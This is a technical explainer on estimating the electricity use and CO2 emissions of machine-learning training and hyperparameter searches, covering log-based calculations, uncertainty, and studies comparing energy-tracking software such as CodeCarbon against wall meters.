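# Estimating the Energy Use and CO2 Emissions of Machine-Learning Training and Hyperparameter Tuning

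## How a training log becomes kilowatt-hours and CO2

Training a machine-learning model means running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a body of data. The program usually runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once, or on similar chips such as Google's TPUs. These chips draw electricity for as long as the program runs, and power stations emit greenhouse gases when they generate that electricity. Developers seldom publish the electricity use or emissions from training. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) found in *Hugging Carbon* that fewer than 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, came with any figure for their environmental footprint.

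Other people therefore reconstruct the figures from whatever records exist, and their estimates can be badly wrong. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) revised an earlier estimate for one Google project down by a factor of 88. The calculation is a series of multiplications, but it is hard to find the right number for each step, starting with how much computing took place.

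### Training steps, trials and searches

A training program works through its data in batches, sets of examples that the model processes together. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes processing one batch, called a training step, in two parts. First, the model makes a prediction for each example, and the program compares the predictions with the correct answers and adds up the error. The program then works out how each parameter contributed to that error and adjusts all of them slightly. A run can take from a few hundred to millions of steps. Each step takes roughly the same time as long as the model, batch size and hardware stay the same, which makes step counts useful for estimating energy use.

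Hyperparameters are settings that this cycle doesn't adjust, so a person or a second program has to choose them. They include the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, and the number of layers in the network. There is usually no formula for a good value, so researchers run a series of trials, each of which trains and scores a model with a different combination of settings. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that takes more than two hours to train on a small standard dataset using one type of rented cloud machine. A hundred such trials would occupy the machine for more than eight days.

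The search method affects how easily someone else can count the trials later. In a grid search, the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination, so the number of trials is known before the search begins. Five learning rates, five batch sizes and four network depths make 100 trials, and adding a fourth hyperparameter with three values makes 300.

Random search draws each combination from chosen ranges until the budget runs out. If the budget is a length of time, such as 12 hours, only the log shows how many trials took place. Random search works well even when some hyperparameters don't matter. Franceschi and colleagues give an example where three hyperparameters matter and the good values fill half of each one's range. In that case, 23 random draws give a 95% chance of at least one good combination, however many unimportant hyperparameters the search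 also varies.

Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next combination of hyperparameters, sometimes where the model's predictions are uncertain and sometimes close to the best result. It typically needs fewer trials, although the advantage can be modest. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimization, recommends comparing any such method with random search given twice the budget, a simple benchmark that is hard to beat.

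Any of these searches can include early stopping, which ends a poor trial before it has used all its steps. ("Early stopping" can also mean ending a single run when its score on held-out data stops improving.) *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (2020), on Amazon's cloud tuning service, describes a rule that ends a trial once it looks likely enough to finish with a worse score than an earlier one. The freed machine then starts on the next combination. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* advises researchers to give every trial in a study the same maximum number of steps, and to run many short trials before a few long ones. So "100 trials of 10,000 steps" in a paper may describe a maximum that most of the trials never reached.

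The final run is the training run that follows the search and produces the released model. All of a project's other runs are development runs: searches, ablations (runs that leave out one component to see what it contributed), failures and crashes.

### What the logs contain

On a shared computing cluster, a scheduler, commonly Slurm, assigns machines to jobs and keeps an accounting record of each job. SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for Slurm's accounting command, lists fields for a job's start, end, elapsed time, final state, allocated hardware and machine names. Elapsed time multiplied by the number of allocated GPUs gives GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor reserved or used for one hour. The number of training steps, or updates to the model, is in the training program's own log. Slurm's "job steps" are parts of a job that the scheduler launches separately, and are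 unrelated to training steps.

The log mainly lacks power data. Slurm has an energy field, but it stays empty unless the cluster's administrator has enabled one of the plugins described in SchedMD's *acct_gather.conf* manual. According to that manual, the figure reflects a job's real consumption only if the job had exclusive use of its hardware. The log also doesn't record which electricity grid supplies the cluster, only the names of the cluster and its machines. It can show that a job lacked exclusive access to a machine, but not how to divide the power used by the fans, memory and processors among the jobs running there at the same time.

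A researcher can also miss hours by querying the log with the default settings. Without a start date, the command normally lists only jobs since midnight. If Slurm returned an interrupted job to the queue under the same number, the command lists only the latest attempt. The earlier attempt also used electricity, but it appears only if the researcher requests duplicate records.

### From power to energy to CO2

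Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a device uses energy. Energy is power accumulated over time. A GPU that draws 300 watts for one hour uses 300 watt-hours, or 0.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A faster chip may draw more power than a slower one and still use less energy for the same job, because it finishes sooner.

The general formula for a project is:

energy (kWh) = sum over all jobs of (chips × hours × average power per chip in kW) × server overhead × PUE

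emissions (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh)

The average power should be the mean over the whole job, including moments when the chip waits for data. An energy tracker, software that reads or models a machine's power while a job runs, can supply this figure. A wall meter, which sits between the machine and its electricity supply, measures everything the machine draws. Without either, estimators often use the thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's rated power for the chip. Multiplying running time by an assumed constant power gives a static estimate. In *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) released an online calculator that works roughly this way, using the GPU type, training time and location that a user enters. They warned of a large margin of error. In *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon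 impacts of ML/AI applications*, Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues (2026) point out that rated power is too high if the chip is partly idle, and too low for the whole machine because it covers only the chip.

Server overhead is a multiplier that accounts for the energy used by the rest of the machine, including the host processors, memory, fans, power supplies and network. Researchers often assume a value for it, and their values differ. *Mapping the Schedule x Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training* (2026), which reports a large grid of small training runs, uses 1.30. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, takes two multipliers from the research group Epoch AI, 1.53 for the server and 1.14 for other computing equipment, which together give 1.74. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy behind language models, also takes 1.74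 from Epoch AI. The first paper's log of 2,020 GPU-hours at an average of 600 watts gives 1,702 kWh with an overhead of 1.30 and a PUE of 1.08. With an overhead of 1.74, the same log would give about 2,280 kWh.

A single multiplier also hides the effect of machine size. Wang and colleagues add 20% to the GPU power, then a fixed 350 watts per machine for the host and network. The total is 1.31 times the GPU power for a machine with eight 400-watt GPUs, and 2.08 times for a machine with one.

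Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and power distribution add 20% to the equipment's electricity use. Patterson and colleagues give a US average of 1.59 for 2020 and 1.11 for a Google data center in Iowa.

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It varies by place and time, and people estimating emissions also disagree about which figure to use for the same place. The emissions estimate is in CO2e, the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect as the mixture of gases emitted.

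Patterson and colleagues give a real example, the training of a translation model, Transformer (Big), on eight P100 GPUs for 3.5 days, or 672 GPU-hours. Measured power averaged 296 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the host machine. With the US average PUE of 1.59, the training used 316 kWh, which at 0.429 kg of CO2e per kWh comes to 136 kg of CO2e. The calculation leaves out a separate server overhead because multiplying by 1.5 would count the host twice.

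The P100 is rated at 300 watts, so a static estimate that ignored the host would have been within 2% of the measured 296 watts. That agreement is partly luck. The measurement included host power, so the chip itself must have drawn less than 296 watts, and the estimate would have overstated the chip's power by about as much as it left out for the host. A second model averaged 271 watts on the same GPUs.

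### Three ways to obtain the hours

Timestamps are the most direct source for GPU-hours. A job's end time minus its start time, multiplied by the number of GPUs, gives the GPU-hours reserved. This total includes time spent loading data, saving copies of the model, testing it and waiting. All of these use electricity, but a waiting GPU draws less power than a busy one, so average power measured only while the GPUs were busy will be too high for the whole reservation.

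If a log has step counts but no timestamps, the training hours can be estimated from the time per step. Google's advice on starting a machine-learning project defines training time as time per step multiplied by the total number of steps, and time per step as batch size divided by the number of examples processed per second. A batch of 64 examples at 128 examples per second therefore takes half a second. A short test run is enough to measure the time per step, but it has to use the same hardware, model and batch size as the original run. Doubling the batch size on a fully busy GPU, for example, roughly doubles the time per step. This method leaves out the time spent between steps, so it tends to give fewer hours than timestamps would.

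With only a published paper to go on, an estimator can work from the arithmetic:

GPU-hours = total arithmetic operations ÷ (achieved throughput per GPU in operations per second × 3,600)

For language models, a common approximation for the numerator is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Achieved throughput, the number of operations a chip performs per second in training, is usually far below the manufacturer's advertised peak. Transformer (Big) needed 1.61 × 10^19 operations, and each P100 performed 6.7 trillion per second, which reproduces the 3.5 days. Using the chip's peak of 19 trillion would have given 1.2 days, about a third of the actual time. The second model ran at only 4.7 trillion operations per second per chip on the same hardware, so throughput measured on one model does not apply exactly to another.

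Without a measurement, estimators assume that a chip runs at a typical fraction of its peak speed. Wang and colleagues use 35% for Nvidia's A100 GPU and 45% for the newer H100. Those fractions can be reasonable for well-tuned language models but very wrong for other models. Dainelli and colleagues cite measurements of three weather models on H100s: Aurora reached 37.2% of the peak, GraphCast 1.03% and SFNO 0.022%. Assuming 45% for all three would underestimate the hours by a factor of 1.2 for Aurora, about 44 for GraphCast and about 2,000 for SFNO. Much of the shortfall came from GPUs waiting for data, and replacing the real data with synthetic data raised SFNO's throughput 44-fold. The error in energy would be smaller than the error in hours, since waiting chips draw less power, but the operation count alone isn't enough to work out how much smaller.

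### A worked example: 100 trials, most of them short

Suppose a researcher plans a search of 100 trials at 10,000 training steps each (all numbers in this example are invented). Early stopping ends 75 of the trials at 2,000 steps, and the other 25 run to the end. The search takes 75 × 2,000 + 25 × 10,000 = 400,000 steps instead of the planned 1,000,000. Each step takes 0.5 seconds on one GPU that draws an average of 300 watts. The server overhead factor is 1.5, PUE is 1.2, and carbon intensity is 0.35 kg of CO2 per kWh.

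| | From the steps actually run | From the plan, ignoring early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| GPU-hours | 55.6 | 138.9 |
| Energy of the GPU alone | 16.7 kWh | 41.7 kWh |
| With server overhead | 25 kWh | 62.5 kWh |
| With PUE | 30 kWh | 75 kWh |
| Emissions | 10.5 kg CO2e | 26.3 kg CO2e |

The estimate in the right-hand column is 2.5 times too high because the step count is wrong, though the other inputs are correct. A researcher could just as easily underestimate the energy use. Counting only the completed trials and leaving out the other 75 would give 250,000 steps and 18.75 kWh, which is 37.5% too low.

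### How uncertainties combine

Each number in the formula is uncertain, and because the formula multiplies them, their errors multiply too. If running time and average power could each be off by a factor of 1.2, and carbon intensity by a factor of 1.3, the result could be off by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.87 when all three errors go in the same direction. The true emissions of the search above could then be anywhere from 5.6 to 19.7 kg.

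If the errors are independent, some of them will usually cancel. The way to combine them is to take the logarithm of each factor, which turns multiplication into addition, then square the logarithms, add them, take the square root and convert back:

exp(√((ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.3)²)) ≈ 1.44

That narrows the range to between 7.3 and 15.2 kg. Wang and colleagues use a simpler version that squares and adds the percentages directly, which here gives 41%. The two methods agree closely when errors are small, but the simpler one can produce impossible results when they are large. For models with nothing published beyond a parameter count, it gives an uncertainty of 90% to 150% either way, and anything above 100% would allow negative emissions.

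The largest uncertainty contributes most to the combined factor, so an estimator with limited time should reduce it first. Halving the 30% uncertainty would lower the combined factor from 1.44 to 1.34, while removing one of the 20% uncertainties would lower it only to 1.38.

The assumption that the errors are independent may not hold. Small variations in time per step between trials largely average out over 100 trials, but an error in average power does not, because every trial's calculation uses the same value. Neither range covers facts the estimator missed. Overlooking early stopping, for example, produced an error of a factor of 2.5, well outside the worst case of 1.87.

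Some published totals differ because they count different things, and both can be correct. In the example, a single full trial uses 0.75 kWh and the whole search uses 30 kWh, 40 times as much. Either number is a defensible answer to how much energy it takes to train the best model, and a more accurate meter would not bring them closer. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, note that training emissions vary significantly depending on whether the total covers one run or also includes hyperparameter searches and failed runs. Wang and colleagues count only the training of the released model, partly because developers often do not disclose their searches. Dainelli and colleagues want researchers to log every experiment from the start and report the cumulative total next to the final run.

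Totals also differ in what they count for equipment. Some include the electricity that machines draw while idle, or the embodied emissions from manufacturing the hardware, spread over its hours of use. Some also add server overhead. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* multiplies measured GPU power by 1.74 to account for this overhead before applying PUE. Earlier work applied only PUE, so the paper's method gives a total 74% higher from the same power readings.

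## Energy-tracking software tested against power meters

An energy tracker supplies the average power in the formula. Most trackers are free Python packages that run alongside a training program and report the total kilowatt-hours when it ends. Several research groups have run them on machines that also had a wall meter and compared the totals. When set to cover the whole machine, CodeCarbon, one of the most popular trackers, gave totals from 30% below the meter's to 2% above. The gap depended mostly on how much of the machine's power use the software could read and what it assumed about the rest.

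### What the software can read

Static calculators multiply the running time by a rated power, without taking any readings. The online calculator from Lacoste and colleagues, which later studies call ML CO2 Impact, does this for one GPU and assumes full use throughout. Green Algorithms, another online calculator, also includes the processor and memory. It accepts a usage factor, the percentage of the hardware's capacity that the job used, but defaults to 100%.

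Trackers read sensors inside the machine. Since 2011, Intel has built energy counters called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) into its processors. Each counter keeps a running total, so software finds a job's energy use by subtracting the reading at the start from the reading at the end. Jay, Ostapenco and colleagues (2023) explain in *An experimental comparison of software-based power meters* that Intel's first version calculated energy from the processor's activity, while versions since the Haswell generation measure it.

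RAPL covers the processor and, on some machines, the memory. It leaves out fans, the motherboard's chipset and the energy lost in the power supply, according to CodeCarbon's documentation. Huo (2026), in *Tooling More Tools*, used sensors on a computer's internal power lines and found that RAPL can also underestimate the processor's own energy use. The error is hard to correct because it varies with the processor's generation and architecture and the instructions it runs.

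Nvidia's GPUs have a power sensor on the card. Software can read it through NVML, Nvidia's programming library, or through nvidia-smi, a command-line program that uses NVML. The reading covers the whole card, including the GPU's memory, but nothing else in the machine.

Most trackers have no power reading for main memory, so they estimate its power use with a rule of thumb. Older versions of CodeCarbon assumed 3 watts for every 8 GB, or 192 watts on a server with 512 GB.

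### CodeCarbon's fallbacks

On Linux, CodeCarbon uses RAPL to measure the processor's energy use if it can, but often it can't. CodeCarbon's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, since a security fix, Linux lets only administrators read the RAPL files by default, and that most containers and virtual machines don't have the RAPL counters.

CodeCarbon's *Methodology* sets out what happens next. The software looks up the processor's TDP in a list of more than 2,000 Intel and AMD models. If the model is missing from the list, CodeCarbon allows 4 watts per thread (a thread is one of the parallel streams of work that a processor can handle). If it can't identify the processor at all, it uses 85 watts. It then adjusts the TDP for how busy the processor is:

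power = TDP × (0.1 + 0.9 × load³)

Here load runs from 0 for an idle processor to 1 for a fully busy one. The estimate for a processor with a TDP of 100 watts would be 10 watts when idle, 21 watts at half load, 56 watts at 80% load and 100 watts at full load.

The formula applies when CodeCarbon tracks the whole machine, which is the default. In process mode, which estimates one program's share, the estimated power rises in a straight line from zero with the program's processor use. A program that keeps half of the same processor busy would be assigned 50 watts, more than double the whole-machine figure. According to the documentation, the code gives no source for the cube, the 10% floor or the straight line.

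CodeCarbon's developers compared the whole-machine fallback formula with RAPL on several processors. The formula's estimates ranged from roughly 60% below RAPL's readings to roughly 190% above them, depending on the processor and the load, so a researcher can't assume that the formula always errs in the same direction.

CodeCarbon has no such fallback for the GPU. If it can't reach a supported GPU library, it leaves the GPU out of the total, which would remove the largest item in most training jobs. For memory, current versions guess the number of modules from the total capacity and allow about 5 watts for each, or less per module when there are many. This rule assigns 38 watts to a server with 1 TB, compared with 384 under the old rule. The developers call the new rule a step in the right direction, because memory power follows the number of modules more closely than the number of gigabytes,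 but they have no source for its values either.

CodeCarbon logs at startup which method it is using to track the processor's energy use, so anyone who plans to publish a CodeCarbon figure should save the log as well as the result. The software also has silent fallbacks for choosing a carbon intensity, the last of which is a world average.

### Two training runs on a metered server

*How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (Bouza Heguerte, Bugeau and Lannelongue, 2023) tested the trackers on real training jobs. The main machine was a server in Grid'5000, a French research computing network. It had eight V100 GPUs, two Intel processors, 512 GB of memory and a wall meter that took a reading every second. No one else used the server during the tests.

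The first job trained a very small network to recognize handwritten digits. It ran on one GPU for 57 seconds. The second trained a network to remove noise from photographs, using all eight GPUs for about two hours. The percentages below are shares of the wall meter's total, and the energy figures exclude PUE.

| | Digit classifier (57 seconds) | Image denoiser (2 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Wall meter | 13.0 Wh | 2.10 kWh |
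| CodeCarbon | 12.5 Wh (96%) | 1.69 kWh (80%) |
| CarbonTracker | 8.6 Wh (66%) | 1.35 kWh (64%) |
| Eco2AI | 7.1 Wh (55%) | 1.10 kWh (60%) |
| experiment-impact-tracker | 1.6 Wh (13%) | 1.32 kWh (63%) |
| ML CO2 Impact | 38.0 Wh (292%) | 4.80 kWh (229%) |

Bouza Heguerte and colleagues published the 60% for Eco2AI, but their own energy figures give 52%. They report single runs, although they repeated the jobs to check that the numbers were consistent.

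The static calculator, ML CO2 Impact, was furthest from the meter. Its figure for the denoiser is equivalent to each of the eight GPUs drawing 300 watts for two hours, but the GPUs were only 14% busy on average because the job was too small for the server. The same training finished sooner on just two of the GPUs, in 77 minutes.

CodeCarbon came closest to the meter, and Bouza Heguerte and colleagues concluded that its method was more accurate than CarbonTracker's. Both packages read the processors through RAPL and the GPUs through NVML. They differ mainly on memory, which CarbonTracker also reads through RAPL and CodeCarbon estimated with its rule of thumb. That estimate added 0.37 kWh to CodeCarbon's total for the denoiser, which accounts for the whole difference between the two packages. CodeCarbon may have come closer because it overestimated the memory and so made up for fans and power-supply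 losses that neither package covers. Even with the 38 watts that current versions allow for a server with twice the memory, its total would have been about 1.40 kWh, or 66% of the meter reading.

PUE also produced an accidental match. CarbonTracker's original output for the denoiser was 2.09 kWh, close to the wall meter's 2.10, because the software had multiplied its 1.35 kWh estimate by a default PUE of 1.55. That multiplier allows for cooling and power distribution outside the server, which the meter did not cover. Experiment-impact-tracker also output 2.09 kWh, using a default PUE of 1.58. A user who took either figure as the server's energy and then applied the data center's PUE would count the same overhead twice.

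The denoiser run also gives a rough check on CodeCarbon's fallback formula for processor power. The two processors had a TDP of 135 watts each and were 16% busy on average. At a steady 16% load, the formula gives 28 watts for the pair, while RAPL recorded about 110. The formula cubes the load, so it would give a higher result for a load that varied around 16%. Using 28 watts would have lowered CodeCarbon's total for the job by only about 10%, because the processors used a small share of the energy.

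The most relevant result for hyperparameter searches comes from a test in which Bouza Heguerte and colleagues trained the denoiser for ten epochs (passes through the training data) at each of three batch sizes. CodeCarbon's memory figures suggest it was in process mode for this test.

| Batch size | Time | CodeCarbon | Wall meter | CodeCarbon as a share of the meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25 min 54 s | 252 Wh | 391 Wh | 64% |
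| 64 | 16 min 29 s | 184 Wh | 280 Wh | 66% |
| 128 | 10 min 30 s | 246 Wh | 320 Wh | 77% |

CodeCarbon and the power meter gave the same ranking of batch sizes by energy use. But the smallest batch used only 2% more energy than the largest according to CodeCarbon, and 22% more according to the meter. Training with the smallest batch took longest, and CodeCarbon missed much of the power that the server draws regardless of workload. A researcher choosing a batch size from CodeCarbon's estimates would therefore see almost no energy savings from avoiding the smallest one.

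The trackers themselves used little energy. Most added about 1% or less to the job's consumption, and Eco2AI added 3.5%.

### Idle power and the share of one program

Bouza Heguerte and colleagues also measured the server's energy use while it sat idle for as long as each job had taken. A 53-second digit-classifier run used 12.96 Wh, and the idle server used 10.95 Wh in the same time. A ten-epoch denoiser run, which took 16 and a half minutes, used 280 Wh, compared with 204 Wh idle. Idle consumption therefore made up 84% of the first total and 73% of the second. The server drew about 745 watts when idle, and the two jobs added about 136 and 276 watts.

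A wall meter measures the whole machine and can't separate the programs running on it, which makes it difficult to judge a tracker that estimates one program's share. Experiment-impact-tracker, for example, scales its readings by how much of the processor and GPU the program uses. Its 1.6 Wh for the digit classifier was 13% of the meter's total, but close to the 2.0 Wh that the job added to the idle consumption. That might be a fair figure for someone sharing the server, but for someone who reserved the whole machine, it leaves out most of the electricity used during the reservation.

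The per-process tools also don't measure the same thing consistently. On the denoiser, experiment-impact-tracker reported 63% of the meter's total, although training itself accounted for only about 27% of the energy in the ten-epoch run and idle power for the other 73%. Jay and colleagues ran two memory-heavy programs at the same time and used two other tools, PowerAPI and Scaphandre, to divide the processor's power between them. The tools gave different results for which program used more, and there was no independent measurement to check them against. CodeCarbon's process mode divides only the processor and memory energy, and attributes the full energy of a shared GPU to whoever is running the tracker.

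Idle power also helps explain why researchers choose such different values for server overhead, including the 1.30 and 1.74 mentioned earlier. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues trained the denoiser on three machines with a wall meter attached. Dividing the meter's total by CodeCarbon's GPU reading gives an overhead of 1.93 for the eight-GPU server, 1.67 for a desktop computer with one GPU and 1.30 for a laboratory server with three. The eight-GPU server's figure was high partly because its GPUs were so lightly used.

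### The gap grows with the load

If trackers missed a fixed number of watts, a researcher could measure the gap once and add it to every result. Jay and colleagues tested this on the same type of Grid'5000 server. They compared nine software tools with a wall meter while running standard programs from the NAS benchmarks, which imitate scientific calculations. These programs don't train models, but they push the processors, memory and GPUs much harder than the digit classifier did. They ran each experiment ten times.

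The software's power readings rose and fell with the meter's, with a correlation of about 0.95. However, for every additional watt the software recorded, the meter's reading rose by about 1.17 watts in the processor tests and 1.18 in the GPU tests. Jay and colleagues suggest that fans and power-supply losses, which increase with the load, account for the difference. The meter's reading also stayed high for a while after some GPU tests, perhaps because the fans were still cooling the machine. An accurate correction therefore needs a fixed part for idle components and one that grows with the load. Jay and colleagues warn that both parts may differ between machines.

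In the processor tests, CodeCarbon 2.0.0 reported almost twice as much energy as other tools that read RAPL. The old memory rule probably explains much of this difference. It would have added 192 watts on this server, while the RAPL tools' power readings for processors and memory together were around 200 watts. The wall meter's reading was far higher than any of the tools' estimates, so the extra watts brought CodeCarbon's estimate closer to it.

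The static calculators often came closer to the meter than the trackers did. As with the P100 GPUs earlier, the rated power exceeded the actual draw by roughly as much as the calculators missed by leaving out parts of the server. They did worse on the MG benchmark, in which the GPUs were partly idle during one phase. A static estimate can be accurate for a steady, demanding job if the user knows how busy the hardware was, but it can be far off for a job that underuses the hardware, as the 229% for the denoiser shows.

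### Fifty models on one workstation

Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, ran 30 image classifiers and 20 language models on a workstation with an Intel i9-13900K processor and an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU. He plugged the machine into an inexpensive household energy meter, pointed a camera at the display and used software to read the digits. Each image classifier ran for two minutes and each language model for 15, and he averaged the results of three runs.

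CodeCarbon 3.0.1 always underestimated energy use, typically by 20–30%. The static estimate ranged from about 40% too low to 40% too high. It assumed a constant 300 watts, the value for the RTX 4090 in the calculator from Lacoste and colleagues, but the meter recorded up to 534 watts, for a language model with 24 billion parameters. Small models used less than 300 watts, so the static estimate was too high for them. Part of the error came from the calculator's value, since Nvidia rates the card at 450 watts.

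Fischer also ran the image classifiers on the processor alone, and the absolute errors were far larger. For one classifier, CodeCarbon was off by 5,225 watt-seconds per 1,000 images on the processor and by 12 on the GPU. The percentage error did not necessarily grow as much, because a processor generally needs much more energy than a GPU to classify the same images.

All of these experiments tested inference, which means running models that are already trained. Training loads the machine differently, so the exact percentages don't carry over, but the causes of the errors do. CodeCarbon misses the fans, motherboard and power-supply losses in either case, and a constant power value can't fit both small and large models. The closest training result comes from Bouza Heguerte and colleagues' desktop computer, where CodeCarbon's estimates were 15% too low for the digit classifier and 12% too low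 for the denoiser. These errors are in the same direction as the inference errors but about half as large.

### How much of the time the GPU sensor measures

Trackers generally treat the GPU's power reading as a measurement, but the sensor has errors too. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs from 12 generations. They wrote a program that switched a GPU between high and low power at chosen intervals and compared nvidia-smi's readings with that pattern. For some cards, they also placed a meter that took 5,000 readings per second between the power supply and the GPU.

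On the A100 and H100, the sensor produced a new value every 100 milliseconds, but each value averaged only 25 of those milliseconds, so the sensor covered 25% of the running time. On the older Volta and Pascal generations, which include the V100 and P100, it covered 10 of every 20 milliseconds, or 50%. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a processor, it covered 20% of the GPU's time and 10% of the processor's. On some consumer cards, such as the RTX 3090, it covered all of the running time.

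Results can also vary with the Nvidia driver and the type of reading. On the H100, the "instant" reading uses the 25-millisecond window, while the "average" reading covers a second and lags behind the work. On the GH200, the instant reading that nvidia-smi lists for the GPU also included the CPU's power. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source power meter, notes that researchers often lengthen their GPU test programs by several orders of magnitude to get enough readings.

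Partial coverage causes the largest errors when the GPU's work repeats in time with the sensor. If a program alternates between heavy and light work every 50 milliseconds, the sensor's window may cover only the heavy part every time, or only the light part. When Yang and colleagues tested a pattern that repeated every 100 milliseconds on an A100, the errors had a standard deviation of up to 30%. They reduced it to below 5% by inserting several 25-millisecond pauses so that the window covered different parts of the pattern.

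They then measured nine practical programs, including the image model ResNet-50 and the language model BERT. Running a program once and accepting nvidia-smi's figures gave an average energy error of 39.27%. Their corrected procedure reduced this to 4.89%:

- run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds, with eight short pauses if the sensor has gaps;
- repeat the whole measurement four times, with random delays in between;
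- discard the readings from the start, while the reported power is still rising, and shift the rest to allow for the sensor's delay.

The remaining 5% came from the sensor's calibration. Nvidia documented nvidia-smi as accurate to within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that the error was proportional, usually within 5% of the reading, or up to 35 watts at the H100's maximum of 700 watts. Each card had its own fairly constant error, so comparisons between jobs on the same card are more reliable than those between cards. Repeating a measurement on one card won't remove this error, though some of it may cancel across a large cluster.

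The 39% figure is a poor guide to training runs that last for hours, because startup delays hardly matter over that time and training steps usually vary enough in length for the sensor's window to fall on different parts of them. The figure is more relevant to very short trials and to estimates extrapolated from a few training steps.

CodeCarbon now avoids one kind of sampling error by reading a running total of energy from the GPU, where the card provides one, instead of occasional power values. According to its documentation, this total includes the effect of sharp changes in power between readings, which are 15 seconds apart by default. Nvidia cards older than the Volta generation have no such counter, so the software takes a power reading from them every second. Yang and colleagues tested power readings, not the running total, so their results don't show whether the counter has the same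 gaps.

### EA-HAS-Bench: good totals from bad epochs

Software can introduce further errors through the way it queries the sensor. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) found an example in EA-HAS-Bench, a benchmark for methods that search for good network designs and hyperparameters. Its creators, Dou and colleagues, trained only a sample of networks because training every candidate would take too much computation. They recorded the sample's energy use and fitted a model to predict energy use for the rest. Errors in the recorded energy would pass into those predictions.

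Kocher and colleagues repeated the data collection with the benchmark's published code. They trained 500 randomly chosen networks on one GPU of a four-H100 server and connected a laboratory power meter to the server's supply. To isolate the GPU's power, they subtracted RAPL's figures for the processors and memory from the meter's reading, then another 811 watts for everything that no sensor covered.

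The energy reported by nvidia-smi had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter readings over full training runs, but only 0.64 over single epochs. The code was supposed to take ten readings per second, or about 118 in an average epoch of 11.8 seconds. In 39% of the epochs it took ten or fewer, and all of those epochs appeared to use little power. Excluding them raised the single-epoch correlation to 0.95. When the group read the sensor directly through NVML, the correlation was 0.99 for single epochs too. The group concluded that nvidia-smi was responsible but did not work out why the readings were missing.

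The original benchmark probably doesn't contain this error. Kocher and colleagues believe that Dou and colleagues used NVML for their published data and that the switch to nvidia-smi came in a later version of the code. Anyone who collected new data with that later code could be affected. The error would do the most harm in searches that compare candidates after a few epochs and stop the energy-intensive ones early.

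The totals were also less accurate than a correlation of 0.99 might suggest. A full run on one GPU used a median of 67 Wh, and nvidia-smi's total was lower than the meter's by a median of 8.3 Wh, or about 12%. Part of that gap may come from the adjustment to the meter readings, which subtracted 811 watts for power that no sensor covered. The group describes that figure as a lower bound, so the adjusted readings may still include power that the GPU didn't use.

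Kocher and colleagues tested CodeCarbon on the same server and found that its estimate was 10.3% below the wall meter's reading. CodeCarbon's old rule assigned 750 watts to the server's 2,000 GB of memory, while RAPL measured 12. This 738-watt overestimate offset most of the 811 watts that the software couldn't measure. With a realistic memory figure and no other change, CodeCarbon's estimate would have been several hundred watts further below the meter's reading.

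### Why the results range from 70% to 102%

The table brings together the comparisons of CodeCarbon with a wall meter, with CodeCarbon set to cover the whole machine.

| Study | Machine | Work | CodeCarbon as a share of the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouza Heguerte and colleagues | Server, 8 V100s | Training, 57 s | 96% |
| | | Training, 2 h | 80% |
| | Laboratory server, 3 Titan Xps | Training, 45 s | 102% |
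| | | Training, 1 h 13 min | 95% |
| | Desktop, 1 Titan V | Training, 57 s | 85% |
| | | Training, 1 h 49 min | 88% |
| Kocher and colleagues | Server, 4 H100s | Training on one GPU | About 90% |
| Fischer | Workstation, 1 RTX 4090 | Inference, 2–15 min | 70–80% |

Differences between software versions probably explain part of the range. Fischer used version 3, which has the new memory rule, while the older comparisons used a rule that could add hundreds of watts on a large server. The older estimates agreed more closely with the meters, but this is weak evidence that a current version would do as well, because it would probably give lower readings on those servers.

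A tracker also misses more energy when parts without sensors use a larger share of the machine's power. That share differs between desktops and servers, and between busy and idle machines. Power-supply losses lower every tracker result relative to the wall meter, because the internal sensors measure electricity only after it has passed through the supply. If a supply is 90% efficient, the wall meter records 111 watts for every 100 that reach the components.

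The shortest runs deserve the least weight. The meters on the laboratory server and the desktop took one reading per minute, so each took only one reading for the digit classifier. Bouza Heguerte and colleagues warn that these values, including the 102%, may not be exact.

With this much variation, measuring the machine itself is better than using a correction factor from another study. Kocher and colleagues measured their server's total power when idle and during a demanding processor test, then subtracted the sensor readings, which left 783 watts when idle and 941 watts under stress. Adding each value to the sensor readings for a training job gives a range for the job's true power. A moderate load, a program that calculates prime numbers, left 811 watts, and using that value reduced the maximum error from 10.3% to 6.6%.

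Calibration doesn't require a wall meter if the server has a baseboard management controller, a small built-in computer that monitors the hardware and often records total power. On the Grid'5000 server, however, Jay and colleagues found that the controller's readings were lower than the wall meter's because the controller sits behind the power supply. Calibrating against such a controller would still leave out the power supply's losses.

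## Hyperparameter searches with energy recorded for each trial

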